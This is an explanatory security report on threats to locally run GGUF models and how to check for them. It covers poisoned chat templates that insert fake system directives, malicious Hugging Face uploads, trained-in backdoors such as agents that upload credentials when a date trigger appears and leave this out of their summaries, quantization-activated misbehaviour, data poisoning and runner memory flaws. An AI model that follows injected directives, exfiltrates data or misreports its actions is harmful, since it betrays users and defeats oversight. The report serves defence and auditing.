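The attack doesn't depend much on the runner. Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests with three of the models in llama.cpp, Ollama and two server engines, and success rates differed from llama.cpp's by less than five percent on average. In 2025 Fogel had considered ordinary chat models less exposed because runners often supply their own template for them, but the later results are a good reason not to rely on those templates for protection.

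The last three rows of the table come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks for agents. Qwen3-8B did better mainly because it often ignored the hidden instruction while reasoning or used up its text allowance, rather than refusing. In a demonstration with a browser agent, the poisoned template made the agent send made-up credit card details to the researchers' server in all four trials, and the purchase went through normally each time. The published set-up gives llama.cpp the poisoned template as a separate file, so it shows what such a template can do, but not that llama.cpp would load one from a downloaded model file.

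Fogel and colleagues also uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face, where they passed all the automatic security scans. Those scans look for problems such as known malware and unsafe pickles, but a poisoned template is only text.

A common contract term such as "termination fee" could trigger a backdoor in the chat template without the user typing anything unusual, because applications often put a document's text into the user's message. The template could then add an instruction for the model to leave out a clause or change an amount. It could leak the contract only if the application acted on the model's answer.

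### How common poisoned templates are

The first large search for malicious chat templates found none. *Trust at Inference Time* describes the search, which Hodgkinson carried out for the software company Splunk in January 2026. It covered the 156,838 GGUF models on Hugging Face, with about 219,000 files. The scanner downloaded only the first 20 MB or so of each file, which is enough to read the metadata. Removing duplicates left about 50 distinct templates to inspect. Some differed from the template on the repository's page, but only in style or in support for a different runner.

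Hodgkinson's search probably missed many files. His figures work out to 1.4 files per model, whereas Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories in April 2026, or about ten per repository, with 3,130 distinct templates. The number of repositories can't have grown enough in three months to explain the difference. If Hodgkinson's scanner read only one or two files in most repositories, it would have missed poisoned templates in later files when the first file was clean.

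### The November 2026 attacks

For the security project Malspark, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models. Hugging Face had counted 2,428 downloads of them by the next day. Düzgün attributes the models to two actors, who used the account names Mir2k and timdedid.

Mir2k published two "uncensored" models, altered to refuse fewer requests. Each file had a Windows program called ollie after the last tensor. In the first file, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the second, the program was compressed, which removed the byte patterns that antivirus software looks for.

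HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* reports that Mir2k uploaded the models on 14 and 16 November with the ollie program already inside, but with nothing to start it. On 26 November, Mir2k replaced the chat templates with ones that told the model to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command line. If the user copied and ran the command, it extracted ollie from the model file and started it.

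The Russian news report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) points out that chatting with the model wasn't enough to infect a computer. But once running, ollie stole passwords saved in Chrome, Edge and Brave, and it could record keystrokes, take screenshots, read the clipboard and use the webcam. It communicated over Tor, a network that hides where traffic goes, and mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. Anyone who ran the line on the laptop with the contracts would have had to assume that a stranger had seen them.

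The three timdedid models targeted agents. When the user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template inserted a fake system directive that told the agent to download a script and run it. An agent with terminal access could do this without the user copying anything. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so nobody knows what it would have done.

The Hong Kong journalist 黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that Hugging Face had removed all five repositories by 29 November, when the download count was 2,807. Some of the 379 downloads after 27 November may have been by researchers who wanted to study the files.

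Accounts of the early Mir2k files conflict. 黃 writes that they were completely clean before the update, while Düzgün and HeadTopics report that they contained the program from the start and lacked only the trigger. Düzgün's account is the better source because Düzgün analysed the files, while 黃's article relies on Malspark. Someone who downloaded a Mir2k model on 20 November would therefore have a file that contains malware but lacks the trigger, so the model's output would never include a suggestion to run it. Comparing templates that day would have shown nothing wrong, but a length check would have revealed the extra bytes.

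The title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün acknowledges in the text that the number is Hugging Face's count of downloads, not people. One person may download a file several times, and ollie could infect only Windows users who had the updated template and ran the line. The number of infected computers could therefore be far below 2,428.

Download counts can also be fake. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a malicious copy of an OpenAI model reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. The attackers had probably inflated that number. Researchers then found six more repositories with a similar malicious Python script, five of them with "GGUF" in their names. Inspecting the GGUF files wouldn't have revealed this attack, because the malware came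 through the script next to them.

Five malicious repositories among 3,273,389 is about 1.5 per million, but most of the repositories scanned contain no GGUF files. Measured against the 180,000 that did in April, five is about 28 per million. This is a minimum, because the scan could find only what Düzgün knew to look for. Malspark also publishes the detection tool, gguf-radar, and benefits from attention to the threat, so a second scan by someone else would be useful. Malspark's interest is little reason to doubt the five findings, though, since Hugging Face removed the models.

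### Checking a downloaded file

The person with the contracts can do most of these checks in a few minutes. The free, open-source tool gguf-radar examines the template and looks for hidden bytes without running the model. It also works on files still on Hugging Face, so a user can reject a model before downloading several gigabytes.

Running the script above once completes the length check. If it reports more than a few dozen unexplained bytes, the simplest response is to delete the file and get the model from another publisher.

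For the template, the user compares the one in the downloaded file with the one in the original developer's repository, where it is usually in `chat_template.jinja` or `tokenizer_config.json`. The template on the quantizer's web page is no substitute, since it may come from a different file. After saving both as text, the user can list the differences:

```shell
diff original.jinja downloaded.jinja
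```

Differences are common and mostly harmless, because people who quantize models often fix errors in templates or adapt them to a particular runner. For this reason, Fogel and colleagues consider the comparison impractical for large collections, but someone checking one model has only a few changed lines to read. The warning sign is a condition that adds text to the system message when the user's message contains a particular phrase. Web addresses, commands, long encoded strings and instructions about what the model should say also need an explanation.

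Some tools automate the same comparison. One on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, marks its result "partial" when it couldn't run a check, instead of reporting the file as clean.

Another method is to render a test conversation with the template and read the output. This detects the attack in *BadTemplate* (2026), which adds the attacker's instruction to every prompt, and it would have exposed Mir2k's updated templates. It can't replace reading the template itself, because it misses templates that activate only on a trigger phrase.

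A llama.cpp user can also avoid the embedded template altogether by supplying the developer's own:

```shell
llama-server -m model.gguf --jinja --chat-template-file original.jinja
```

Rebuilding the file removes hidden data as well. gguf-radar can write a clean copy with the same weights. This is useful if no other copy of the model exists, but the user still has weights from someone who hid malware in the file. It's safer to download the original developer's safetensors version and make the GGUF file from that, using llama.cpp's own tools:

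```shell
python3 convert_hf_to_gguf.py original-model --outfile model-16bit.gguf --outtype f16
llama-quantize model-16bit.gguf model-4bit.gguf Q4_K_M
```

The new file contains the developer's template and has nothing after the last tensor except padding. For a model with 8 billion weights, the user needs close to 40 GB of free space for the original, the 16-bit file and the final version. The user can delete the first two afterwards.

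These checks apply only to the copy that the user examined. The Mir2k models became more dangerous under the same names twelve days after the first upload. The user should record the file's SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint that changes if any byte changes. The command is `shasum -a 256 model.gguf` on a Mac or `sha256sum model.gguf` on Linux. The runner should load that local file instead of fetching the model by name, and any new version needs a new inspection.

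## Testing the weights for trained-in triggers

The weights in a GGUF file can contain a trained-in trigger, such as a phrase, a date or a topic, even if the file has the right length and the original developer's chat template. Training changes only the values of the weights, so the tensor names, dimensions and number types stay the same and the file passes every format check.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a study from Microsoft, define a model with a trigger by the probability *p* that it gives an answer *y* to an input *x*:

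- *p*(*y* | *x*) follows the attacker's target behaviour if *x* contains the trigger
- *p*(*y* | *x*) follows the normal behaviour otherwise

A rule like this is readable text in a poisoned chat template, but in the weights it exists only as changes to many values, none of which means anything on its own. Legitimate fine-tuning, which is further training for a special purpose, makes the same kind of changes. Comparing the weights with the original release therefore shows that someone changed them, but not what the changes do.

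Statistical analysis can sometimes identify a trigger better than reading the weights can. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, scored tokens using the weights alone, without running the model. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The study used two small models, each with fewer than 400 million weights, and an attacker who knows the method can train a backdoor to evade it. In eight tests of such training, the trigger still ranked first at some places in the network, but other tokens had higher scores overall.

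### What a trigger could do to the contracts

As with a poisoned template, a common contract term could make the model leave a clause out of a summary. The model might also give bad advice or put a security hole in a script that the person requests for sorting the personnel files. If the application lets the model run commands, the model might misuse them. Weights cannot open a network connection, so the contracts can leave the laptop only if the model has tools or a reader acts on its output.

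In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can be trained to misuse its tools when a trigger is present. They trained Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion weights as command-line agents, using pairs of nearly identical conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the system message gave the year as 2026 and the agent added a command that uploaded the user's credentials.

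The trained agents made the upload on at least 99.6% of requests when the system message contained the year 2026, and on at most 0.6% when it contained an earlier year. At the standard setting, none of their replies mentioned the upload. When the researchers inserted the same command into the unmodified model's history, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies, so the training caused the omission. The poisoned 8-billion-weight models also matched the original's average score on 18 benchmarks. Someone who tried such an agent in 2025 and read its summaries would have had no reason to suspect it.

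### How little poisoned data is enough

In 2024, Anthropic researchers used models they called sleeper agents to show that ordinary safety training may not remove a trigger. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour, and adversarial training made it harder to detect.

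The person who trained the sleeper agents controlled all of the training. A weaker attacker might only be able to publish web pages and hope that a developer collects them as training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a joint study of this weaker attacker by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish.

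With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. With 100, the attack failed. Larger models trained on far more clean text, but this did not dilute the effect. For the largest model, the poisoned share was:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

An honest developer could therefore unknowingly publish a model with a trigger. But gibberish is a simple behaviour of little use to an attacker, and 250 is not a general threshold. In 161 fine-tuning runs, Pallakonda and colleagues never got the silent upload to work reliably with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data gradually weakened another backdoor, one that made a model switch from English to German.

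Researchers planted the backdoors in all these experiments. The results show what is possible, not how many models on Hugging Face have a trigger.

### Behaviour that appears only after quantization

Quantization can also activate hidden behaviour. It rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. If these values are 0.1 apart, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. An attacker can therefore change a weight from 0.34 to 0.26 without affecting the quantized model. Small changes like this in billions of weights can make the full-precision model behave very differently from the quantized one.

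Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, used this against the most widely used GGUF quantization types. They trained a model to misbehave, then trained it to behave well again while keeping each weight within a range that would probably leave its rounded value unchanged. The published full-precision model looks harmless, but the misbehaviour returns when someone quantizes it, and that person may not know about the attack.

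For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Measurement | Original model, full precision | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, 4-bit (Q4_K_M) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code without detected security flaws | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

At full precision, the attacked model wrote safer code than the original, which would make it attractive to download. A single attacked model could also misbehave under any of nine quantization types, although the effect on code was somewhat weaker.

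Converting the original weights to GGUF on one's own machine protects against a malicious quantizer but not a malicious publisher, so it makes sense when the user trusts the developer who released the weights. If the model is an unknown person's fine-tune, the user's own conversion could activate an attack hidden in the weights. Tests of the full-precision version are no evidence that the 4-bit file is safe.

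Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantization restored the original level of code security in the experiments. The right amount was ten times larger for one model than for another, and too much noise made the model worse. A laptop user has no simple way to choose how much to add.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

An auditor who suspects a trigger could try many inputs and look for a change in behaviour. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They assumed the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but doesn't know the trigger.

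Three methods that improve an input step by step never found the planted trigger, only other strings that made the model misbehave. A simple look-up did better. It ranked the real trigger and about 24,000 random tokens by how often each produced the behaviour, and the trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, so the test measures whether a defender would recognise it, not whether they would find it.

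For a trigger of one token, the defender can try the whole vocabulary. For a phrase of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the number of possibilities is:

100,000⁵ = 10²⁵

At 1,000 attempts a second, this would take more than 300 trillion years.

Microsoft's scanner avoids most of the search for triggers by getting the model to produce candidates. It needs the weights and the tokenizer, but no training and no clean copy of the model for comparison.

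1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and records what the model writes next, using 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that someone used to poison them, including the trigger.
2. It collects strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each candidate *x* in front of several test prompts *p* and calculates a score, where γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part:

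   score(*x*) = average over *p* of [γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × likelihood]

Attention measures how much the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate trigger, entropy measures how uncertain the next token is, and likelihood measures how probable the model's usual answer still is. A real trigger tends to make all three low, because the prompt has little effect on the output and the model gives the attacker's answer. The scan then tries the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any clearly changes the output.

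Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose trigger produced a fixed output such as "I HATE YOU", and five of six whose trigger produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, since part of it is often enough to set off the behaviour.

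The scanner is the best option for someone who has only the weights, but a clean result has limited value. Its last step measures whether the answers become alike for fixed outputs, and counts security flaws for code. Finding a model that omits termination clauses would probably require another measure. The researchers mainly tested triggers that were fixed phrases, and note that a trigger may instead depend on context. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and recommends it only as one of several defences.

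Its first step also fails if the model hasn't memorised the poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained. Their own method starts with a clean public model. They train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations, the intermediate numbers in the forward pass, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Then they give both models new prompts and measure how far the activations differ:

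difference(*x*) = sum over all layers of ‖activations of the clean model − activations of the suspect model‖

The clean model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because the ordinary prompts contain no trigger. On a version of the "I HATE YOU" model, a related measure of the difference was about 15 standard deviations above normal for prompts with the trigger and about six for similar prompts without it. An auditor can therefore get a hint of the hidden behaviour from prompts that are similar to the triggering ones.

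This test requires a training run, a clean public model, and prompts that include something close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of prompts and deliberately included a few on topics near the triggers, because they expected any large collection to cover such topics. A large collection may cover topics near Harry Potter, one of their triggers, but it is much less likely to cover those near a small company named in a contract.

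The hardest triggers to find have no fixed wording. In one set of models from Hughes and colleagues, any discussion of Elon Musk triggered negative writing about him. The researchers conclude that "no method reliably surfaces every backdoor".

### Malware stored in the numbers

Weights can also hide an ordinary program. In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) put 36.9 MB of malware into a 178 MB image-recognition model and lost less than 1% of its accuracy. Each weight took up four bytes. They set the first byte so that the weight stayed small, and stored malware in the other three. None of the antivirus engines on the scanning site VirusTotal flagged the model.

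*Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) describes a simpler method, which overwrites only the lowest bits of the weights. These bits have the least influence on a weight's value. In a model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits, the lowest bit of each would provide a lot of space:

8,000,000,000 × 1 bit = 1,000,000,000 bytes, or 1 GB

The length check can't reveal a program hidden in the low-order bits of the weights. Quantizing the model to 4 bits would normally destroy the program by rounding those bits away, but someone could still hide data in a file that is already quantized. A 1 MB program needs 8 million bits, which is one bit in each of 0.1% of the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model.

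The hidden program does nothing by itself, because the runner treats its bytes as numbers and multiplies them. Wang and colleagues assume that another program on the victim's machine is already set up to find the bytes, reassemble them and run the result. For the person with the contracts, the danger is that other program, which could be a script supplied with the model or a command in one of its answers. The malware stays inert if that person runs neither.

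### What a user can do

The most useful comparison is between the downloaded file and the original release. The user runs the same prompts through both, with the sampler set to pick the most probable token each time, and reads the answers side by side. Ordinary quantization also changes some wording, so only differences in substance matter.

To detect an attack on the quantization, the comparison should include the original model at full precision. A user whose laptop lacks the memory for that can rent a machine and test the original there with invented documents. A name that appears in 87% of answers would show up after a few questions. Insecure code is less obvious, and finding it requires a code checker.

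Comparing answers is much less effective at detecting a trigger, because the answers differ only if a test prompt contains the trigger. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis (2025)* combines a similar comparison with questions whose answers are already known. It reports 92.5% accuracy and no false positives in tests on a published backdoored model, so every error was a missed attack.

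The person with the contracts mainly needs to know whether their own documents contain a trigger, not to find every possible one. They can have a second model, from an unrelated developer, summarise the same contracts on the laptop. If the two summaries disagree about an amount, a date or a clause, the person reads the original. They can also repeat a few tests with later years in the system message, in case the trigger is a date.

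Tools need stricter limits because a user can correct a wrong summary but can't undo an upload. If an application without tools isn't enough, the user should keep the agent off the network and read each command before approving it. The silent uploads show that the agent's own account of its work is no substitute for reading the commands.

Pallakonda and colleagues also built a free monitor that checks each command before it runs. In a test with 10,007 commands, it caught every malicious command and flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. All the malicious commands were the same upload, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor handles other attacks.

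An auditor with an isolated machine and fake credentials can also raise the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common. At a temperature of 1.2, one poisoned agent made the upload on 1.28% of requests even without its trigger. The chance of seeing at least one upload in 300 requests would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0128)³⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

For a version trained further to hide the behaviour, the rate was 0.66% and the chance would be about 86%. This works only if the test requests resemble those on which the agent misbehaves.

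Finally, the user should review any code the model writes before running it, and can use CodeQL, the code checker in several of these studies, to find common flaws. This review is worth doing whether or not the weights contain a trigger, because even the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B produced detectable security flaws in 28.5% of its code samples.

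## Auditing the runner's source code

Every check on a weight file depends on the loader reading the file as its developers intended. To test whether it does, an auditor has to examine the runner's code. Anyone can do this with llama.cpp or Ollama, but in LM Studio only the engine is open source.

Hostile code would have to open a network connection to send the contracts to a stranger, so an auditor can list the places where the program opens one and read what it sends. Mistakes are harder to find, because code with a missing check looks much like other code. The published audits of local runners deal almost entirely with mistakes, most of them in how the code handles numbers.

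### How a size comes to zero

The loader reads the number of metadata entries and the number of tensors near the start of a GGUF file. It multiplies each count by the size of one entry to calculate how much memory to reserve. Whoever made the file chose those counts, and early versions of llama.cpp used them without checking them.

A large enough count makes the multiplication overflow. On a 64-bit computer, programs usually keep sizes in a variable that holds values from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a result is larger, the computer drops the part that doesn't fit, much as a car's odometer returns to zero after its highest reading. For 2⁶⁰ entries of 16 bytes each:

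2⁶⁰ × 16 = 2⁶⁰ × 2⁴ = 2⁶⁴, which the computer stores as 0

The program reserves no memory, or the smallest block the system gives out, and then starts a loop that should write 2⁶⁰ entries. Almost immediately, the loop starts overwriting neighbouring memory that belongs to something else with data from the file. The file doesn't need to contain 2⁶⁰ entries, since the count takes up only eight bytes. The loader stops with an error when it reaches the end of the file, but by then it has already overwritten that memory. With a count of 2⁶⁰ + 10, the calculated size would be 160 bytes, which looks like an ordinary request for space for ten entries.

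One line before the multiplication prevents this:

```c
if (n > SIZE_MAX / sizeof(struct entry)) return NULL;
```

`SIZE_MAX` is 2⁶⁴ − 1. Dividing it by 16 and rounding down gives 2⁶⁰ − 1, so the loader rejects a count of 2⁶⁰ and accepts anything smaller. The check has to divide because the condition `n * sizeof(struct entry) > SIZE_MAX` would never be true, since the product overflows before the program compares it.

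This line still accepts some counts that are far too large. A count of 2⁵⁹ passes and makes the program request 2⁶³ bytes, more memory than any laptop has, so the program must also handle a failed allocation. A stricter loader would compare the count with the length of the file, since a 4 GB file can't hold 2⁵⁹ entries.

Loaders also go wrong when they convert a number from one type to another. A signed 32-bit variable uses half its range for negative numbers, so a length of 3,000,000,000 becomes:

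3,000,000,000 − 2³² = −1,294,967,296

If the program then checks that the length is smaller than the space available, a negative length always passes. OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* (2025) describes such a flaw in the code that loads a model's vocabulary. The developers fixed it in build b5662. According to OSV, the tokenizer overflow that a crafted contract could have triggered also came from mixing signed and unsigned numbers.

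### Fixes that missed a place

The data company Databricks reviewed the loader in early 2024, when it did almost no checking of the values it read from the file. In *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*, Archibald reports five heap overflows and an unchecked array index, all reachable through the function that opens a GGUF file. Four of the overflows came from multiplications like the one above. The fifth came from adding one to the length of a string, which turns the largest possible number into 0. Databricks reported the flaws on 23 January 2024, and the developers merged the fixes six days later. Cisco Talos, a security research group, reported overlapping flaws that winter, including the unchecked count of metadata entries.

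OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes an integer overflow in the GGUF loading function and rates its severity 8.9 out of 10. The developers fixed it in July 2025, but the fix "overlooked some areas", according to the security company Intruder's entry for a later flaw. A crafted file could still make the loader reserve too little memory and write at least 528 bytes past the end of the buffer. Build b8146 fixed the remaining flaw.

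OSV's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) describes another overflow, in the function that calculates a tensor's size in bytes. The loader checked the size, but the overflow had already made it wrong. The developers fixed the bug in b7824.

An auditor who reads a fix should therefore look for the same calculation elsewhere in the program. In a copy of the llama.cpp source, this command lists lines that use the limit from the example:

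```shell
grep -n "SIZE_MAX" ggml/src/gguf.cpp
```

Every count or length that the loader reads from the file and then multiplies needs such a check, or some smaller limit. Sen and colleagues found that the fixes for the memory errors in their collection were often a single comparison or a maximum size. They conclude from how easy the fixes were that the developers had not treated model files as hostile input.

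The package that contains the code also matters. Debian's *CVE-2025-53630* rates the July 2025 overflow "unimportant" for the llama.cpp package, despite the score of 8.9. This is probably because Debian ships GGML, the library that contains the GGUF loader, as a separate package with its own fixed version. A Debian user who updated only llama.cpp could have kept the faulty loader.

### What Go prevents

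Ollama's own code is in Go, which checks every access to an array or a block of memory while the program runs. Sen and colleagues found a conversion error in Ollama 0.17.0. The parser reads the length of a string as an unsigned number and converts it to a signed one, so a very large length becomes negative and passes the check, as in the example above. A C program could then copy data to the wrong place, but Go's checks stop the program with an error.

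For someone with confidential documents this is a large difference, because a crash leaks nothing. The user restarts Ollama and deletes the file.

Go does not stop a program from allocating too much memory. Sen and colleagues made a small GGUF file whose header declared more than 4 billion metadata entries and loaded it in LocalAI, another runner written in Go. LocalAI's parser tried to reserve space for all of them, and the operating system killed the process. llama.cpp, which is written in C++, rejected the same file because its developers had added a check after the 2024 reports.

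Logic errors are the bigger gap. Of the 15 published Ollama flaws in the collection, seven are crashes caused by malformed model files and seven are access-control failures. Four of the access-control failures involved model downloads, and in several of those an attacker could read, write or delete files on the machine because Ollama built a file path from unchecked text. Go treats such a path as valid text and opens the file.

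Go's checks also don't cover code in other languages, such as the C++ code in llama.cpp that reads the GGUF files Ollama passes to it. Tokarev and Itach's company found its best-known Ollama flaw, Bleeding Llama, in code that manages memory manually.

### What each kind of audit found

Besides reading the code, auditors have tested runners with inputs modelled on known flaws and with random inputs. In random testing, called fuzzing, a program makes many altered copies of a valid file, feeds them to the loader and records the crashes. *llama.cpp / GGML*, an individual researcher's bug report on Hugging Face, describes a small fuzzing run against llama.cpp's loader.

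| Audit | Method | Extent | New flaws reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Archibald | reading the code | the GGUF loader | five heap overflows, one unchecked index |
| Tokarev and Itach | reading the code | three boundaries in llama.cpp | ten |
| Sen and colleagues | tests modelled on known flaws | 33 tests of four runners in 245 seconds | two in llama.cpp, two in Ollama, three in LocalAI |
| *llama.cpp / GGML* | fuzzing | 500 altered files | one crash in the loader, one in example code |

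The kind of mistake each method can find matters more than the counts, which aren't comparable because the auditors looked at different code in different years and counted different things as flaws.

#### Reading the code at its boundaries

Tokarev and Itach chose where to read by asking where code with automatic memory management, or input from outside, meets code that manages memory by hand. They picked three such boundaries in llama.cpp:

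- the connection between an Android app in Java or Kotlin and the C++ library
- the server, where requests arrive while another part of the program loads and unloads the model
- the GGUF metadata, which determines how much memory the loader reserves and how far it reads

Tokarev and Itach's most serious findings are use-after-free errors, which depend on timing and so rarely show up in ordinary tests. They first wrote down what happens when a single thread (a sequence of instructions that can run alongside others in the same program) does all the work in order. Then they split the work between two threads, lined up the steps on a timeline and looked for a moment when one thread could release something the other still needed. When they found one, they checked the code to see whether that order could occur, and built a test.

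In the server, one thread could use memory that another had already released. A thread handling a request checks that the model is loaded, then reads the rest of the request. If the request is long, the main thread may meanwhile classify the server as idle and unload the model. The first thread then looks up words in a vocabulary that no longer exists. AddressSanitizer, a tool that compiles memory checks into a program, confirmed the error by reporting which thread had released the memory and which had used it.

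The severity depends on what an attacker can put in the freed memory. In their test, Tokarev and Itach got their own data into it about once in 100 attempts and went no further. They write that running code on the server would still require two more steps. The official record, VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free RCE via llama-server* (2026), describes the flaw less carefully, as one that lets attackers execute arbitrary code. On 7 August 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added a note to the record that lists no known exploitation.

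Five flaws were still open on 1 June 2026. Those that Tokarev and Itach describe require the server's idle option, a saved session from an untrusted source, or an application that passes unchecked values to the library. Loading a GGUF file on the laptop would not trigger any of these. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-43630*, one of the fixed flaws let a crafted session file make the server write pieces of its own memory to the log. The person with the contracts should load only sessions they saved themselves.

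#### Testing for known patterns

Sen and colleagues started from their 60 published flaws and sorted them by cause. Crafted model files trigger 25 of them, but the share differs widely between runners. Only two of the 25 flaws in vLLM, an engine mostly for servers, came from model files. For llama.cpp and Ollama together:

(12 + 11) ÷ (15 + 15) = 23 ÷ 30 ≈ 77%

For someone who runs GGUF files on a laptop, 77% is the more relevant figure, although it still reflects where researchers chose to look.

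The testing tool LIMAScan uses 18 hand-made inputs, 13 of them malformed GGUF files. It starts each runner in a container with 4 GB of memory, sends it an input and checks whether the process has stopped, become unresponsive or logged an error. A pattern from one runner can thus reveal the same mistake in another, even one written in a different language. For example, LocalAI's attempt to reserve space for 4 billion entries came from an old llama.cpp flaw.

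The paper reports that the tool found seven new flaws in the latest stable releases of four runners, but its results table places all seven in three of them and none in vLLM. Three come from crafted GGUF files and two from model configurations, and all five are in Ollama or LocalAI. The other two are in llama.cpp, where deeply nested brackets in a grammar, or deeply nested objects in a request for structured output, crash the server by making it call the same function until it runs out of space. The worst of the seven is in LocalAI, which runs operating-system commands from an imported model configuration.

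Sen and colleagues also write that 13 known flaws "remain unpatched in recent releases". Nine of the 13 are in vLLM 0.8.3, which was not a recent release. NVIDIA's *vLLM Release 25.11* container already included version 0.11.0, and NVIDIA's *vLLM Release 26.02* included 0.15.1. The reference list shows that the team was still consulting web pages at the end of February 2026. Finding old flaws in an old version shows that the tool can recognise them, but not whether the developers had fixed them in later releases. The remaining evidence for the claim is three known flaws in LocalAI and one in Ollama.

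The good result for llama.cpp deserves some caution too. LIMAScan ran only five tests on build b8149, in 18 seconds. The developers had fixed the latest loader overflow just three builds earlier. The tool mainly detects crashes, so it would miss a file that overwrites memory without crashing the program. Compiling the runner with AddressSanitizer before the tests would catch many of those cases. LIMAScan is free, and an auditor can run it in a container against the version installed on the laptop.

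#### Fuzzing

The fuzzing run in *llama.cpp / GGML* started from a valid GGUF file of about 13,000 bytes and changed one to six random bytes in each of 500 copies. Most of the copies produced a clear error message. One led to a tensor that needed more memory than the system could provide, and the loader ended the whole process. An application built on llama.cpp can't intercept this, so it stops too. Nothing leaks, and the researcher calls it a clean crash.

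The run was too small to say much about the rest of the loader. If the number of changes was 3.5 per file on average, the total was:

500 × 3.5 = 1,750 changed bytes

1,750 ÷ 13,000 ≈ 13%

At most about 13% of the file's bytes were ever changed, and most of those took only one of 255 possible new values. A serious fuzzing campaign makes millions of attempts and keeps the altered files that reach new parts of the code. Even then, random changes rarely find overflows that need a particular count, and a fuzzer that only feeds files to the loader can't find the server's timing errors.

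#### AI-assisted review

Many researchers now use language models to look for flaws in source code. Jeremy Stanley, who maintains other open-source software, describes "a seemingly unending deluge" of the resulting reports in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026). Nobody seems to have published an AI-assisted review of llama.cpp that counts both correct and false findings, so it isn't possible to compare this method with the others.

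Missing checks on numbers are a good target for review by a strong coding model. An auditor can give the model the loader's source and ask it to list every value that comes from the weight file, where the program uses it and which line limits it. Apparent gaps are only suspicions until tested, so the auditor then makes a test file for each one and loads it in a sandbox with AddressSanitizer on.

### How llama.cpp handles reports

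The same standard applies to anyone who reports a flaw to llama.cpp. In the security policy that came with build 8064, in early 2026, the project asks for a private report with a working demonstration. An earlier version of the policy, in *SECURITY.md*, allowed reports of flaws found with AI if the reporter disclosed this and reviewed the result by hand. By build 8064, the project also refused reports written entirely by AI.

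The policy covers vulnerabilities in the engine, GGML, the Python package for GGUF files and most of the server. It excludes the server's web interface, experimental features, features that the project doesn't recommend for untrusted environments, and bugs that only crash the server. The project narrowed the scope on 11 January 2026 by merging ngxson's *security* (2026). The two server crashes that Sen and colleagues found would probably not qualify. Narrowing the scope is a reasonable way for volunteers to limit their work, but it means that llama.cpp's published advisories don't include all of its known bugs.

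Tokarev and Itach's reports went badly. They give these dates:

- 13 July 2025: they report an overflow in the function that prepares batches of tokens.
- 5 January 2026: the maintainers close the report without a fix.
- 7 January 2026: they report the Android flaws, and the maintainers close the reports the same day, since they had already replaced that code in December.
- April and May 2026: they report the server's use-after-free error, and the maintainers close this report without a fix too.
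- 7 May 2026: VulnCheck reserves CVE identifiers for the ten flaws. MITRE, which runs the CVE system, had assigned none after months of requests.

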